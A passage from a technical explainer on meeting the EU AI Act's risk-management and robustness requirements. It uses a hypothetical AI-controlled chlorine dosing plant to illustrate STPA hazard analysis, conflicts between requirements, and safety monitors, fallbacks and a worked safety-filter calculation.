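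The experts rated agreement with the cited wording highly, but they were not lawyers and did not rate whether the tool had cited the right provisions or missed any. Some objected that subjective wording left unclear how much a developer has to do and how anyone would verify it. A tool can therefore tailor a legal sentence to a system and still leave it vague, as pasting the text does. The two requirements that most experts found unclear were 297 and 353 words long, and one expert advised splitting such requirements into parts that a tester could verify. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also report that the tool selects the relevant articles but doesn't check whether each duty within them applies, so a person still has to do part of step 1.

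Companies may be further behind than the research. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 professionals, most of whom worked on projects affected by the Act. Six of the 15 relied on documented checklists, tables or wikis, and automated evidence collection was not yet in use. Respondents were unsure how to interpret the Act in a concrete project. The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own networks, so the findings show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

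### "Appropriate" and "technically feasible"

None of these methods removes the open terms from the law. Under Article 8(1), the provider judges the "appropriate" level in Article 15(1) in light of the intended purpose, so a level that suits a résumé ranker may be far too low for drinking water. The provider proposes a level, declares the accuracy figures in the instructions and defends them to whoever checks. At the dosing plant, the range of 0.2 to 5 mg per litre is easy to defend because the supplier did not invent it, but the supplier chose the 99.9% figure itself and will find that harder to defend.

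Article 9(5)(a) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The Commission's 2021 proposal used "as far as possible", and legal scholars disagree about whether the change lets a provider consider cost. Some argue that it does, because Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, not minimal. On a stricter reading, "technically" excludes cost, so adding a third chlorine sensor, for example, would count as feasible whatever its price.

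Until a court decides, the supplier should at least avoid writing "infeasible" when it means "expensive". An authority might accept an open argument about cost, but an inspector can disprove a claim of infeasibility by finding a competitor that fits three sensors.

### "State of the art" and new safety techniques

The European Commission's *Article 8* page gives the full phrase as the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft risk standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines this as a developed stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note explains that the term means what people currently and generally accept as good practice, and "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage".

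Suppose a university group publishes a new method for proving that a neural network's output stays within limits. The draft definition doesn't require the supplier to use it. That is sensible, since an immature technique can introduce new faults and a small company cannot follow every conference. The supplier may still adopt the method, but then cannot point to accepted practice and must produce its own evidence that the method works.

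The drawback is that the definition gives each company a reason to wait for others to try a new technique first, even though a technique becomes accepted practice largely because companies use it. This matters more for AI than for pumps and valves, because there is little accepted practice for learned controllers. But the standard changes as practice does, so once several competitors use a method successfully, a supplier that ignores it will find it harder to claim that its system is up to date. Regulators could speed up this change by publishing the evidence from early users.

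### Whether the law should be this open

The best argument for open terms is that no single number could suit every system the Act covers. Even the kind of error that is acceptable differs between systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos to keep out harmful ones, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may tolerate false alerts to catch more thieves. A fixed accuracy figure would suit one of them at best. It would also become outdated quickly, as the technical details in the old product directives did.

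However, open terms such as "appropriate" let each provider set the test for its own compliance. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the same legal duty may lead to materially different checks across organisations, sectors and member states. A careful supplier may lose a contract to a cheaper rival that interpreted the term more leniently. The careful supplier may also be blamed after an accident, when almost any threshold looks too low.

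Both sides could accept open terms in the Act if it were supplemented by detailed rules for each sector. Tamponi and colleagues propose roughly this structure, with general standards for shared vocabulary, domain standards that identify the relevant risks, and a repository of tests and benchmarks that providers can add to. The planned standards are less detailed. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, so the dosing plant's supplier will not be able to determine from the finished standard whether 99.9% is enough.

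### When requirements conflict

Even well-written requirements can conflict. Suppose engineers make the controller act on the average of the last six readings so that it can withstand a single false one. A reading that is 3 mg per litre too high then raises the controller's input by only 0.5. But the six readings are between 0 and 50 minutes old, 25 minutes on average. If the true concentration is falling steadily by 0.02 mg per litre each minute, the average is 0.5 too high. An average of 0.6 would be safely above the limit, but the water would contain only 0.1, which is below it.

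A team that works through the Act one clause at a time could miss this. It would test accuracy under steady conditions and robustness with isolated false readings, and the system would pass both tests. The team would have a passing test report for each clause, but the plant would still send out underdosed water when demand changed quickly.

Human oversight can conflict with robustness in a similar way. If the sensor freezes and a fallback takes control of the dose, an operator who trusts the frozen display may override the fallback and cause the overdose that ROB-1 is meant to prevent. Locking the operator out would prevent this but undermine the override that Article 14 calls for.

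Article 9(4) deals with such cases by requiring providers to give "due consideration to the effects and possible interaction" of applying the requirements together when they choose risk management measures. The aim is to minimise risks more effectively while striking "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures". The paragraph does not rank the requirements, and it does not let a provider drop any of them, since Article 8(1) still requires compliance with them all. The balance concerns how the provider meets the requirements, so a supplier cannot cite Article 9(4) to justify having no override.

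The engineers should compare each new requirement with the existing ones that affect the same signal, actuator or person, and record every conflict. They should also test combinations, such as a frozen sensor during a rapid change in demand while an operator is trying to intervene.

A different design can resolve some conflicts between requirements. With a second chlorine sensor, a sudden gap between the two readings reveals a false reading, so the controller no longer needs the slow average. The same gap can trigger a warning on the operator's display that a reading is unreliable, before anyone overrides the fallback. If no affordable design meets all the requirements, the supplier could offer the system only to plants where demand changes slowly.

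## Carrying out a hazard analysis that also meets the legal duty

ROB-1 requires the dosing system to cope with a frozen sensor because an engineer happened to think of that failure. Article 9(2) of the AI Act requires a more systematic approach, in which the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and repeats the analysis throughout the system's life. The Act doesn't prescribe a method. The dosing plant's supplier chooses STPA, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out for practitioners in the *STPA Handbook*. Its four steps are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could cause them.

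### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to prevent. The supplier lists two: people become ill or die from the water (L-1), and the city goes without drinking water (L-2). The supplier then draws the system boundary around everything it or the waterworks can control, from the chlorine pump to the plant's outlet, including the staff.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, repeat the handbook's three tests for a hazard. It must be a state or condition of the system, it must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it must be something to prevent. Several obvious candidates fail. "The sensor freezes" is a cause inside one component, "heavy rain muddies the river" describes the environment, and "the water contains chlorine" is a state the plant has to be in to do its job. One candidate passes:

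**H-1:** Water leaves the plant with less than 0.2 or more than 5 mg of chlorine per litre.

The worst-case test matters because the plant could send out badly dosed water one night without making anyone ill, perhaps because a storage tank diluted it. H-1 would still have occurred, but an analyst who counted only the nights when people fell ill would not learn about the problem until someone had fallen ill.

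Reversing H-1 gives the first constraint, which is that the concentration at the outlet must stay in range. The second is that if the concentration leaves the range, the plant must detect this and keep the water from reaching customers.

### The control structure

The supplier leaves out legislators and regulators for now and starts at operations management, as Thomas (2020) does in *STPA Introduction*. Because the plant has two automated controllers, its structure has five parts.

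| Part | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Waterworks management | Staffing, procedures and maintenance dates, to the operator | Shift reports, laboratory results |
| Operator | Chlorine target and switch to manual, to the controller; release of a hold, to the monitor | Display, alarms |
| AI monitor | Hold the dose, to the controller | Chlorine reading, the controller's proposed dosing rate |
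| AI controller | Dosing rate, to the pump | Chlorine reading, water flow |
| Dosing process | None | None |

Engineers can do this before the design is final. The table describes the supplier's first sketch, in which the monitor can trigger a hold. The pump then keeps its previous rate until the operator releases the hold.

The arrows can be hard to draw because an AI system's role depends on how people use it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a Dutch system that warns doctors of likely sepsis in premature babies. Officially, the system only advises. But if a hospital requires doctors to act on its warnings, the system effectively controls what they do, and the diagram should show that. The same would be true at the dosing plant if management ordered operators to obey every alarm.

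### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. According to Rismani and colleagues, a complete entry names the controller, the command, the type of error, the context and the hazard. The following entries describe errors in the monitor's hold command, each of which leads to H-1.

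| Type | Unsafe control action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The monitor doesn't hold the dose while the controller raises it in response to a false low reading | Too much chlorine |
| Given | The monitor holds the dose while the water flow is falling sharply | Too much chlorine |
| Too late | The monitor holds the dose only after the controller has raised it to a dangerous level | Too much chlorine, and the hold prolongs it |
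| Too long | The monitor keeps holding the dose after a fault has cleared, while the flow is rising | Too little chlorine |

Whether an action is unsafe depends on the context. Holding the dose is right when a reading is false but wrong when the flow is falling, and a requirement that "the monitor shall hold the dose when it detects an anomaly" would require it in both cases. The control structure contains eight commands, which gives 32 questions. Some will have no hazardous answer, and the analyst should record why.

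### A loss scenario with no faulty part

In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons why an unsafe control action might happen. These include broken equipment, missing feedback and errors in a controller's model of the state. A later version of the *STPA Introduction* slides (Thomas, 2024) calls this model the controller's process model.

In the second row of the table, the pump is adding 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour to 500 cubic metres of water an hour, which gives 2 mg per litre if none of the chlorine reacts. Then the city's storage tanks fill up and the flow drops to 150 cubic metres an hour. The controller correctly proposes cutting the rate to 300 grams an hour, which would keep the concentration at 2 mg per litre.

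The monitor receives the proposed rate but not the flow. In its training data, a single-step cut of 70% occurred only when a controller was malfunctioning, and such a cut could leave germs alive, so the monitor orders a hold and alerts the operator. The pump keeps adding 1,000 grams an hour, and the concentration rises to 6.7 mg per litre. The operator reaches the controls after 50 minutes, within the agreed hour, but by then the plant has sent out 125 cubic metres of overdosed water.

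The sensors were accurate, the controller's command was correct, the pump ran as commanded, the monitor responded to an unusual command as specified, and the operator arrived on time. ROB-1 would not have helped because no sensor froze. The engineers record the missing flow signal as a cause and add the constraint that a hold must keep the concentration in range at every flow that can occur in the plant.

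Thomas (2018) describes an accident of this kind, the crash of an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw in September 1993. The aircraft's software allowed the braking systems to operate only when it had evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. It checked for 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In a crosswind the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The wheel brakes came on four seconds late and reverse thrust nine seconds late. Two people died, although the software had worked as designed. As at the dosing plant, a check intended to prevent a dangerous action had blocked a necessary one. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tonnes.

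### What Article 9(2) still requires

The supplier now has a structured account of how the plant could harm people, but this covers only part of the legal duty. The table compares the account with the four steps of Article 9(2), as the European Commission reproduces them.

| Step in Article 9(2) | What the STPA provides | What the supplier must add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use | H-1, the unsafe control actions and their scenarios | Known incidents at similar plants |
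| (b) Estimate and evaluate risks in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Scenarios in which people misuse the system | How likely and how severe each harm is, and whether the risk is acceptable |
| (c) Evaluate other risks using data collected after release | A control structure to compare with events | The data |
| (d) Adopt measures against the identified risks | Constraints the measures must satisfy | The measures, and evidence that they work |

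Step (b) requires the supplier to add the most to the STPA results. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk standard, prEN 18228, treats risk as having two components, the probability of harm and its severity. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the supplier will have to obtain them from tests and operating data.

The paragraph is also awkwardly worded. Step (a) covers only intended use, step (b) adds misuse, and step (d) requires measures against the risks identified under (a). Under a literal reading, a provider would estimate the risks of misuse without first identifying them and would not have to act on them. This is very unlikely to be the intention, and Article 9(5) refers to risks identified and evaluated under the whole paragraph. The supplier should therefore include misuse from step (a).

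According to the draft standard, misuse can be unintentional and can result from interaction with other AI systems. Both kinds are easy to add to a control structure. An operator who is tired of false alarms might release every hold without checking it, or the waterworks might install a leak-detection AI that shuts valves and changes the flow. Article 9(9) also requires the provider to consider children and other vulnerable groups. Under L-1, the supplier could ask whether infants or people with weak immune systems would become ill at concentrations that healthy adults tolerate.

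The draft's contents list divides risk identification into intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse, the system's characteristics related to risks, and "hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations". Risk estimation, evaluation, testing and risk control have their own headings. The list doesn't include the requirements under each heading, so the supplier should check the full draft before settling the format of its risk file. According to the introduction, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular AI systems. Article 9(10) lets a provider that already manages risks under another EU law, such as a medical device maker, combine the two processes.

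### Causes outside the supplier's control

Someone carrying out an STPA would next ask why the operator took 50 minutes. Perhaps the waterworks had ended its night shift to save money, and the regulator had not inspected the plant for years. The supplier cannot change the waterworks' budget or the regulator's inspection plan.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, show how far such an analysis can reach. They studied a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It applies written rules and may not count as AI under the Act, but the same questions arise. In one scenario, a caseworker trusts a wrong recommendation and denies someone benefits. In another, staff handle complaints one at a time, so nobody notices a pattern and nobody asks the developer for a correction. In a third, the ombudsman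 cannot answer a complaint because the documentation doesn't explain how the municipality tested the tool. When the municipality's own impact assessment asked about error measures, the answer was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

Article 9(3) limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. The supplier's lawyer might argue that the analysis should therefore stop at the operator. Going further costs money and creates documents that an opponent could use in court.

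Article 9(3) limits which risks the supplier must manage, and a single risk can have causes both inside and outside that limit. The supplier can design the system to reduce the risk of an overdose while an operator is absent, whatever the reason for the absence. It can also tell the waterworks how quickly someone must respond and, where appropriate, provide training, as Article 9(5)(c) requires. It usually has to trace the causes before it can tell which ones it can address. Leaving a scenario out of the file offers little legal protection, because the duty covers reasonably foreseeable risks whether or not the supplier recorded them.

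An STPA can also reveal serious causes of accidents that neither design nor information can affect, such as a regulator with too few inspectors. The supplier can note these causes and inform the waterworks, but Article 9 does not require anyone to deal with them.

### Fundamental rights as losses

The risks in Article 9(2) include risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. STPA can cover these because analysts may define any loss that matters to the people concerned. Rismani and colleagues listed loss of patient privacy for the sepsis system, and loss of comfort and autonomy for an insulin-dosing AI system. De Troya and colleagues listed wrongful denial of benefits and the inability to contest a decision.

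At the dosing plant, the monitor's records could show which operator released each hold and how quickly. If the waterworks used these records to rank or dismiss operators, it could interfere with their right to data protection. The supplier adds this interference as L-3, then uses the control structure to find out who can see the records, who decides how to use them, and whether an operator can object.

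STPA is much less helpful for deciding whether an interference with a right is acceptable. H-1 has numerical limits that the plant should always stay within, but many rights have none, and the law allows some interferences if they have a legal basis and are proportionate. The waterworks may have good reason to investigate an operator who released a hold just before an overdose. Whether it may also keep everyone's response times for five years is a legal judgment that can't be made from a control diagram.

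The diagrams themselves also drew an objection in the Dutch study. Its eight participants came from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations, and six annotated maps of the system. The two ombudsman staff added the least. One called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their work, which starts from the person affected. The other pointed out that the link between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. De Troya and colleagues accept that such maps are unlikely to address affected citizens' concerns.

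That limits what the maps can do, but participants contributed knowledge that the city's public register of algorithms lacked, and the researchers found hazards they would have missed using the register alone. The dosing plant's supplier can use STPA to trace how an interference with rights might happen, and ask a specialist in the relevant right to judge whether the interference is justified. CEN-CENELEC's draft has an annex on fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements.

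STPA covers some losses that the law does not. Rismani and colleagues also list losses of money, efficiency and professional reputation. The draft standard is not intended for managing risks to organisations, so the supplier should mark these losses as business matters and keep them out of the legal assessment.

### What counts as a hazard

Under Article 9(5), the residual risk "associated with each hazard" must be acceptable, but the Act doesn't define "hazard". In ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use when they write safety standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm. CEN-CENELEC describes its draft as building on established principles of product safety risk management, where that meaning is usual. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system. The two vocabularies describe the dosing plant differently:

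| At the dosing plant | STPA | Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine; germs in the water | Part of the system or its environment | Hazards |
| Water outside the permitted range leaves the plant | Hazard H-1 | Hazardous situation, once people are exposed |
| People become ill | Loss | Harm |

If the supplier submits a file with H-1 as its only hazard, an assessor who expects a list of sources of harm may conclude that the supplier has overlooked the germs. H-1 also combines two dangers with different effects, overdosing and underdosing. A plant might rarely overdose but often underdose, and a single judgment about the residual risk of H-1 could hide that.

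The supplier can avoid both problems by splitting H-1 into H-1a (too little chlorine) and H-1b (too much) and including the table in its risk file. Each hazard then has its own source of harm, scenarios and residual risk. The wording needs care because even researchers mix the vocabularies. Rismani and colleagues first describe hazards as potential sources of harm, but define them as system states when explaining STPA. De Troya and colleagues list "opaque decision logic" as a system hazard, although under the handbook's first test it looks more like a cause.

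### Evidence from learning systems

Engineers developed STPA for systems whose behaviour people had specified, whereas much of a learned controller's behaviour comes from its training data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys how researchers have applied the method to systems with learned controllers. It covers 31 papers selected from 144 search results, most often about self-driving vehicles. Only two of the 31 modelled the system's development as well as its operation.

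This would be a serious omission at the dosing plant. The monitor ordered the wrong hold partly because its training data contained no nights when the storage tanks filled quickly. An analysis of only the running plant would find the unsafe hold but might not trace it to the person who chose the data. Qi and colleagues therefore extended the control structure to include developers and the internal layers of the model. For an emergency braking system, this added unsafe actions such as providing an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training.

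The developers rated their own version "comprehensive" at finding hazards and ordinary STPA "partial", though they rated theirs as taking more time and effort. Their version was bound to produce a longer list of hazards because it contains more commands. The study supports including training in the analysis, but it doesn't show how many more accidents this would prevent.

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA could be used on three real systems: the sepsis warning, the insulin doser and text-to-image tools for artists. They drew nine control diagrams and found that the four steps worked with some adaptation. They also identified a recurring type of scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system does faster than its safeguards adapt. Rismani carried out the analyses and checked them against the literature and with experts. The study is good evidence that STPA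 can be applied to learning systems, but it did not measure how many hazards STPA finds.

Senczyszyn and colleagues combined STPA with experiments, because nobody can read a neural network's reasons from a diagram. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then flew the obstacle course 20 times at each wind speed:

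| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Without wind, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced the success rate to 90%. The researchers attributed most failures to one unsafe control action, an avoidance manoeuvre of the wrong strength. The analysis therefore gave engineers a specific action to work on.

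The researchers' conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second is harder to accept, because one flight in 20 failed at that speed. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which their analysis defines as a hazard. Twenty successes in 20 flights are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers planned retraining with stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report the results. They also acknowledge that such testing can miss rare cases.

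### Language models as analysts

STPA is repetitive, which makes it attractive to automate. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an entry for each combination of controller, command and one of the four types of unsafe action. The model must fill in every entry or explain why it doesn't apply.

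The researchers ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o produced 45. When they repeated the runs with four of the models, the counts varied by 12% or less in 11 of 12 cases. A supplier could therefore run one model several times, get similar counts and wrongly conclude that the list was complete.

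Because the software forces the models to consider all four types, much of the difference probably comes from how many controllers and commands each model included in the control structure, so people should check that step first. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since it may contain repetition or mistakes. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

Rules written for safety analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Reviewers also need to read the entries marked "not applicable", because in eight cases the tool recorded "not applicable" when one model's answer had been cut off.

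### Older methods and different analysts

Two older methods are still common in safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Supporters of STPA say it finds more causal scenarios than older techniques, and *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides promoting the systems approach, cites controlled studies in which it did.

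The overdose during the hold shows why this is plausible. An FMEA of the plant would cover a stuck pump and a broken flow meter, but nothing broke in that scenario. Still, a careful FMEA team might list "monitor orders an unnecessary hold" as a failure mode and reach the same result. Counting scenarios also doesn't show which ones matter. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would give separate teams the same system and the same amount of time, then check their lists against later accidents. The studies by Qi, Rismani and Senczyszyn and their colleagues did not make this comparison.

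The supplier can use both STPA and traditional techniques. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026), which concerns refuelling ships, describes STPA as complementing those techniques. At the dosing plant, a fault tree can use known failure rates for pumps and sensors, which helps with the estimates required by Article 9(2)(b). STPA is better suited to finding harmful interactions between parts that are each working correctly.

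The result of a hazard analysis depends on who carries it out, whichever method they use. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect an STPA, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

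Comparing lists takes judgment too. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported complete disagreement between two models because the same controllers had different names in each. The supplier could ask two people, one of them from the waterworks, to draw the control structure separately and resolve the differences between their drawings before listing any unsafe actions. An operator would probably have known that the flow drops when the storage tanks fill.

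## Designing automatic monitors, limits and fallbacks

The hazard analysis of the dosing plant showed that the monitor's hold command can cause an overdose when the flow drops. To address this, the plant's supplier could limit the pump, redesign the monitor, add a fallback or put a warning in the manual. Article 9(5) of the AI Act restricts this choice by ranking the measures.

### The order of measures

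The text that the European Commission publishes requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training. Machinery makers have long worked in much the same order. They remove a dangerous edge if they can, guard it if they can't, and warn the user about any remaining danger. People can still be hurt if the guard is removed or nobody reads the warning.

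At the dosing plant, the flow never falls below 150 cubic metres an hour, so a pump that delivers at most 750 grams of chlorine an hour cannot add more than 5 mg per litre. At the full flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, it can add 1.5 mg per litre, well above the lower limit. With such a pump, neither the hold nor a frozen sensor nor a wrong command from the controller could have caused an overdose. The supplier could make the pump a condition of use or set the same cap in the controller's software, but a software fault could remove the software cap.

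The waterworks rejects the smaller pump because the plant sometimes needs a much higher dose of chlorine. After a storm, the river water uses up as much as 4 mg per litre before any is left to protect customers. The supplier records this reason in its risk file. It then reduces the risk by giving the monitor the flow signal it lacked, and looks for mitigation measures for the remaining risk. If the supplier had started with an instruction in the manual to watch the plant while the tanks fill, it would have reversed the legal order, even if the instruction was clear.

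### From the Act's wording to mechanisms

*Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems*, the Act's recital on robustness, gives one example of a technical solution: "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation (fail-safe plans)". The system should do this when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside "predetermined boundaries". Engineers therefore need to set boundaries, detect anomalies, and give the system something safe to do next. Five mechanisms are commonly used for this.

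| Mechanism | Function | Example at the dosing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted operating range | Rules out certain conditions or commands in advance | A pump too small to overdose |
| Input monitor | Checks whether incoming data are plausible and similar to the training data | Flags a chlorine reading that has not changed for an hour |
| Output monitor | Checks the AI system's proposals or their results | Compares the proposed dosing rate with the flow |
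| Safety filter | Changes a proposed action as little as needed to stay within limits | Trims a dose that would push the water above 5 mg per litre |
| Fallback controller | Takes over when the AI system is unreliable | Doses in proportion to the flow |

A restricted range fits Article 9(5)(a) best. The other four mechanisms fit better under (b), because they act only once something has gone wrong or is about to. The distinction is not sharp, since a filter is also part of the design, but a supplier that calls every mechanism "design" will find it hard to show that it tried to remove the risk first.

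The Act does not specify which anomalies or boundaries matter, and the standards may not add much detail. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that standards might be unable to list every robustness technique, but it expected them to set criteria and priorities for choosing measures. Article 9(6) requires providers to use testing to identify the most appropriate measures, so the supplier should try several mechanisms in its simulator before choosing one.

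Flehmig and colleagues, who designed an AI system that forecasts hydrogen leaks while ships refuel, summarise three architectures from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems. Engineers can back up the AI with a conventional controller, use a supervisor function to limit it to a safe subset of actions, or run several models and combine their outputs by voting. The report is guidance and gives no presumption of conformity, but an assessor will probably recognise these architectures.

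### The "data control" proposal

In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) start from the Act's recitals and look for mechanisms in control theory. They quote passages on continuous risk management, human oversight and robustness, and propose an approach they call data control. The name reverses "data-driven control", in which engineers use AI to improve controllers. Most of their examples come from automated driving, but they intend the approach for any AI system that learns from data.

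Ullrich and colleagues' assumption check compares incoming data with the data from development, because a learned system's assumptions are implicit in its training data. Many designs switch to redundant software when the data don't match, but they point out that this does not help if the redundant software receives the same degraded data. They would instead store recent inputs, use expert knowledge to generate dangerous but plausible continuations, estimate each one's probability, and feed the riskiest to the AI system in place of the bad input.

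If a self-driving car lost its view on a motorway, the proposal would have it plan for vehicles overtaking or merging, which are more likely than obstacles everywhere. It could then stop in a way that other drivers can anticipate, whereas a car that assumed obstacles everywhere would brake as hard as possible and surprise the drivers behind. However, the planner treats a generated scene like a real one, so if the experts left out the case that is occurring, the car will act on the wrong scene.

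A second mechanism, online system analysis, compares the system's inputs and outputs during operation with the behaviour that engineers verified. Like a state observer, it estimates something that cannot be measured directly, in this case whether the system is still safe. It does not need access to the network's internal values.

The proposal also combines moving horizon estimation, which uses a sliding window of past data to judge how reliable the AI system's recent predictions were, with model predictive control, which chooses actions by simulating a window of the future. If a car's predictions about other drivers have just proved wrong, the planner gives the next ones less weight and leaves more room. Ullrich and colleagues note that it makes no difference whether the prediction was bad or the other driver broke a rule.

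These mechanisms rely on three properties, which the researchers define through $P(Y|X)$, the probability of each output $Y$ given an input $X$. A system is robust if this relationship is the same under any two circumstances $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ within a range specified in advance:

$$P_{\gamma_1}(Y|X) = P_{\gamma_2}(Y|X)$$

The definition requires engineers to write down each disturbance and its range, which many accuracy tests do not. But the result depends on what $X$ stands for. If $X$ is the sensor reading, a dosing controller with a fixed network passes automatically, because a reading of 1 mg per litre leads to the same dose whether the sensor is working or froze an hour ago. If $X$ is the true concentration, a frozen sensor changes the relationship between concentration and dose, so the controller correctly fails the test.

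Sensitivity covers changes to which the system should respond. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. Suppose a factor such as the flow changes by $\delta$, and $\delta$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The resulting divergence $\Delta P$ in the system's output must then satisfy

$$(\alpha-\epsilon)\,\frac{\delta}{\tau} < \Delta P < (\alpha+\epsilon)\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

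where $\alpha$ is the desired strength of the response and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. In other words, the divergence should grow in proportion to the change. This is a problem for ordinary controllers. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their divergence is the squared difference between their means, divided by $2\sigma^2$. Take a controller that aims for 2 mg per litre and whose dosing rate varies with $\sigma = 10$ grams an hour. If the flow rises by 50 cubic metres an hour, the mean rate rises by 100 grams and the divergence is 50. If the flow rises by 100, the divergence is 200. The controller is responding correctly, yet the divergence has quadrupled where the definition expects it to double, so only a very loose tolerance would let the controller pass.

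Stability applies to systems with an internal memory, whose behaviour can change from one step to the next. After any change in circumstances, the divergence between successive versions of the behaviour must not grow:

$$D_{KL}[t+1] - D_{KL}[t] \le 0, \qquad D_{KL}[t] = D_{KL}\big(P(Y|X)_t \,\|\, P(Y|X)_{t-1}\big)$$

Ullrich and colleagues modelled this on Lyapunov's method, in which engineers find a quantity that never increases and so prove that a system settles. But a Lyapunov function measures the distance from a fixed resting point, while this divergence measures how far the behaviour moved in the last step. If the output follows a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean rises by 0.1 at every step, the divergence is always $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$, so the difference is zero and the system counts as stable. Yet with ten-minute steps, the mean rises by 14.4 a day, without limit.

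Requiring the divergence between successive steps to shrink to zero would not prevent unlimited drift. If the mean moves by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, each divergence is smaller than the last, but the total shift still grows without limit. A better test compares current behaviour with a fixed reference, such as behaviour during validation. In the first example, that divergence is $0.005k^2$ after $k$ steps, so a monitor with its limit at 0.5 would raise an alarm after ten steps, which is within two hours.

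The definition also does not replace a stability analysis of the whole loop. A controller that multiplies the deviation by 2 has no memory, and its input-output relationship never changes, but it can make the deviation grow by half at every step, as calculated in the background section. The definition does not cover changes in the world either. If the waterworks switched to a cleaner reservoir, an unchanged controller could be systematically wrong even if it were stable.

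Ullrich and colleagues present all this as a concept and leave building and evaluating it to future research. They offer no evidence yet that the mechanisms detect real faults. For the dosing plant's supplier, the most useful parts are the written list of disturbances and the comparison of past predictions with measurements, which other researchers have since built.

### A safety filter for the dosing plant

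A safety filter sits between the controller and the pump. Suppose the chlorinated water passes through a mixing tank before it leaves the plant, and incoming water replaces a tenth of the tank's contents in each ten-minute step. If $c$ is the concentration in the tank and $u$ the dose in mg per litre of incoming water, the next concentration is

$$c' = 0.9\,c + 0.1\,u$$

The controller requests a dose $u_{req}$. The filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted dose closest to it:

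$$\min_{u \ge 0}\ (u-u_{req})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.2 \le 0.9\,c + 0.1\,u \le 5$$

With $c = 4.8$ and a requested dose of 8, the next concentration would be 4.32 + 0.8 = 5.12, which is too high. The largest dose that satisfies the constraint is 6.8, so the filter sends 6.8 to the pump. If the controller had requested 6, the filter would have left the dose unchanged. The filter enforces the design constraint during operation, so a concentration of 5.12 is not allowed even if it would improve efficiency.

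Under the model, the filter can always find a permitted dose. At the upper limit, a dose of zero lowers the concentration to 4.5, and at the lower limit, a dose of 0.2 is enough to hold it steady. If the model is exact and the concentration starts within range, it stays there whatever dose the AI controller requests.

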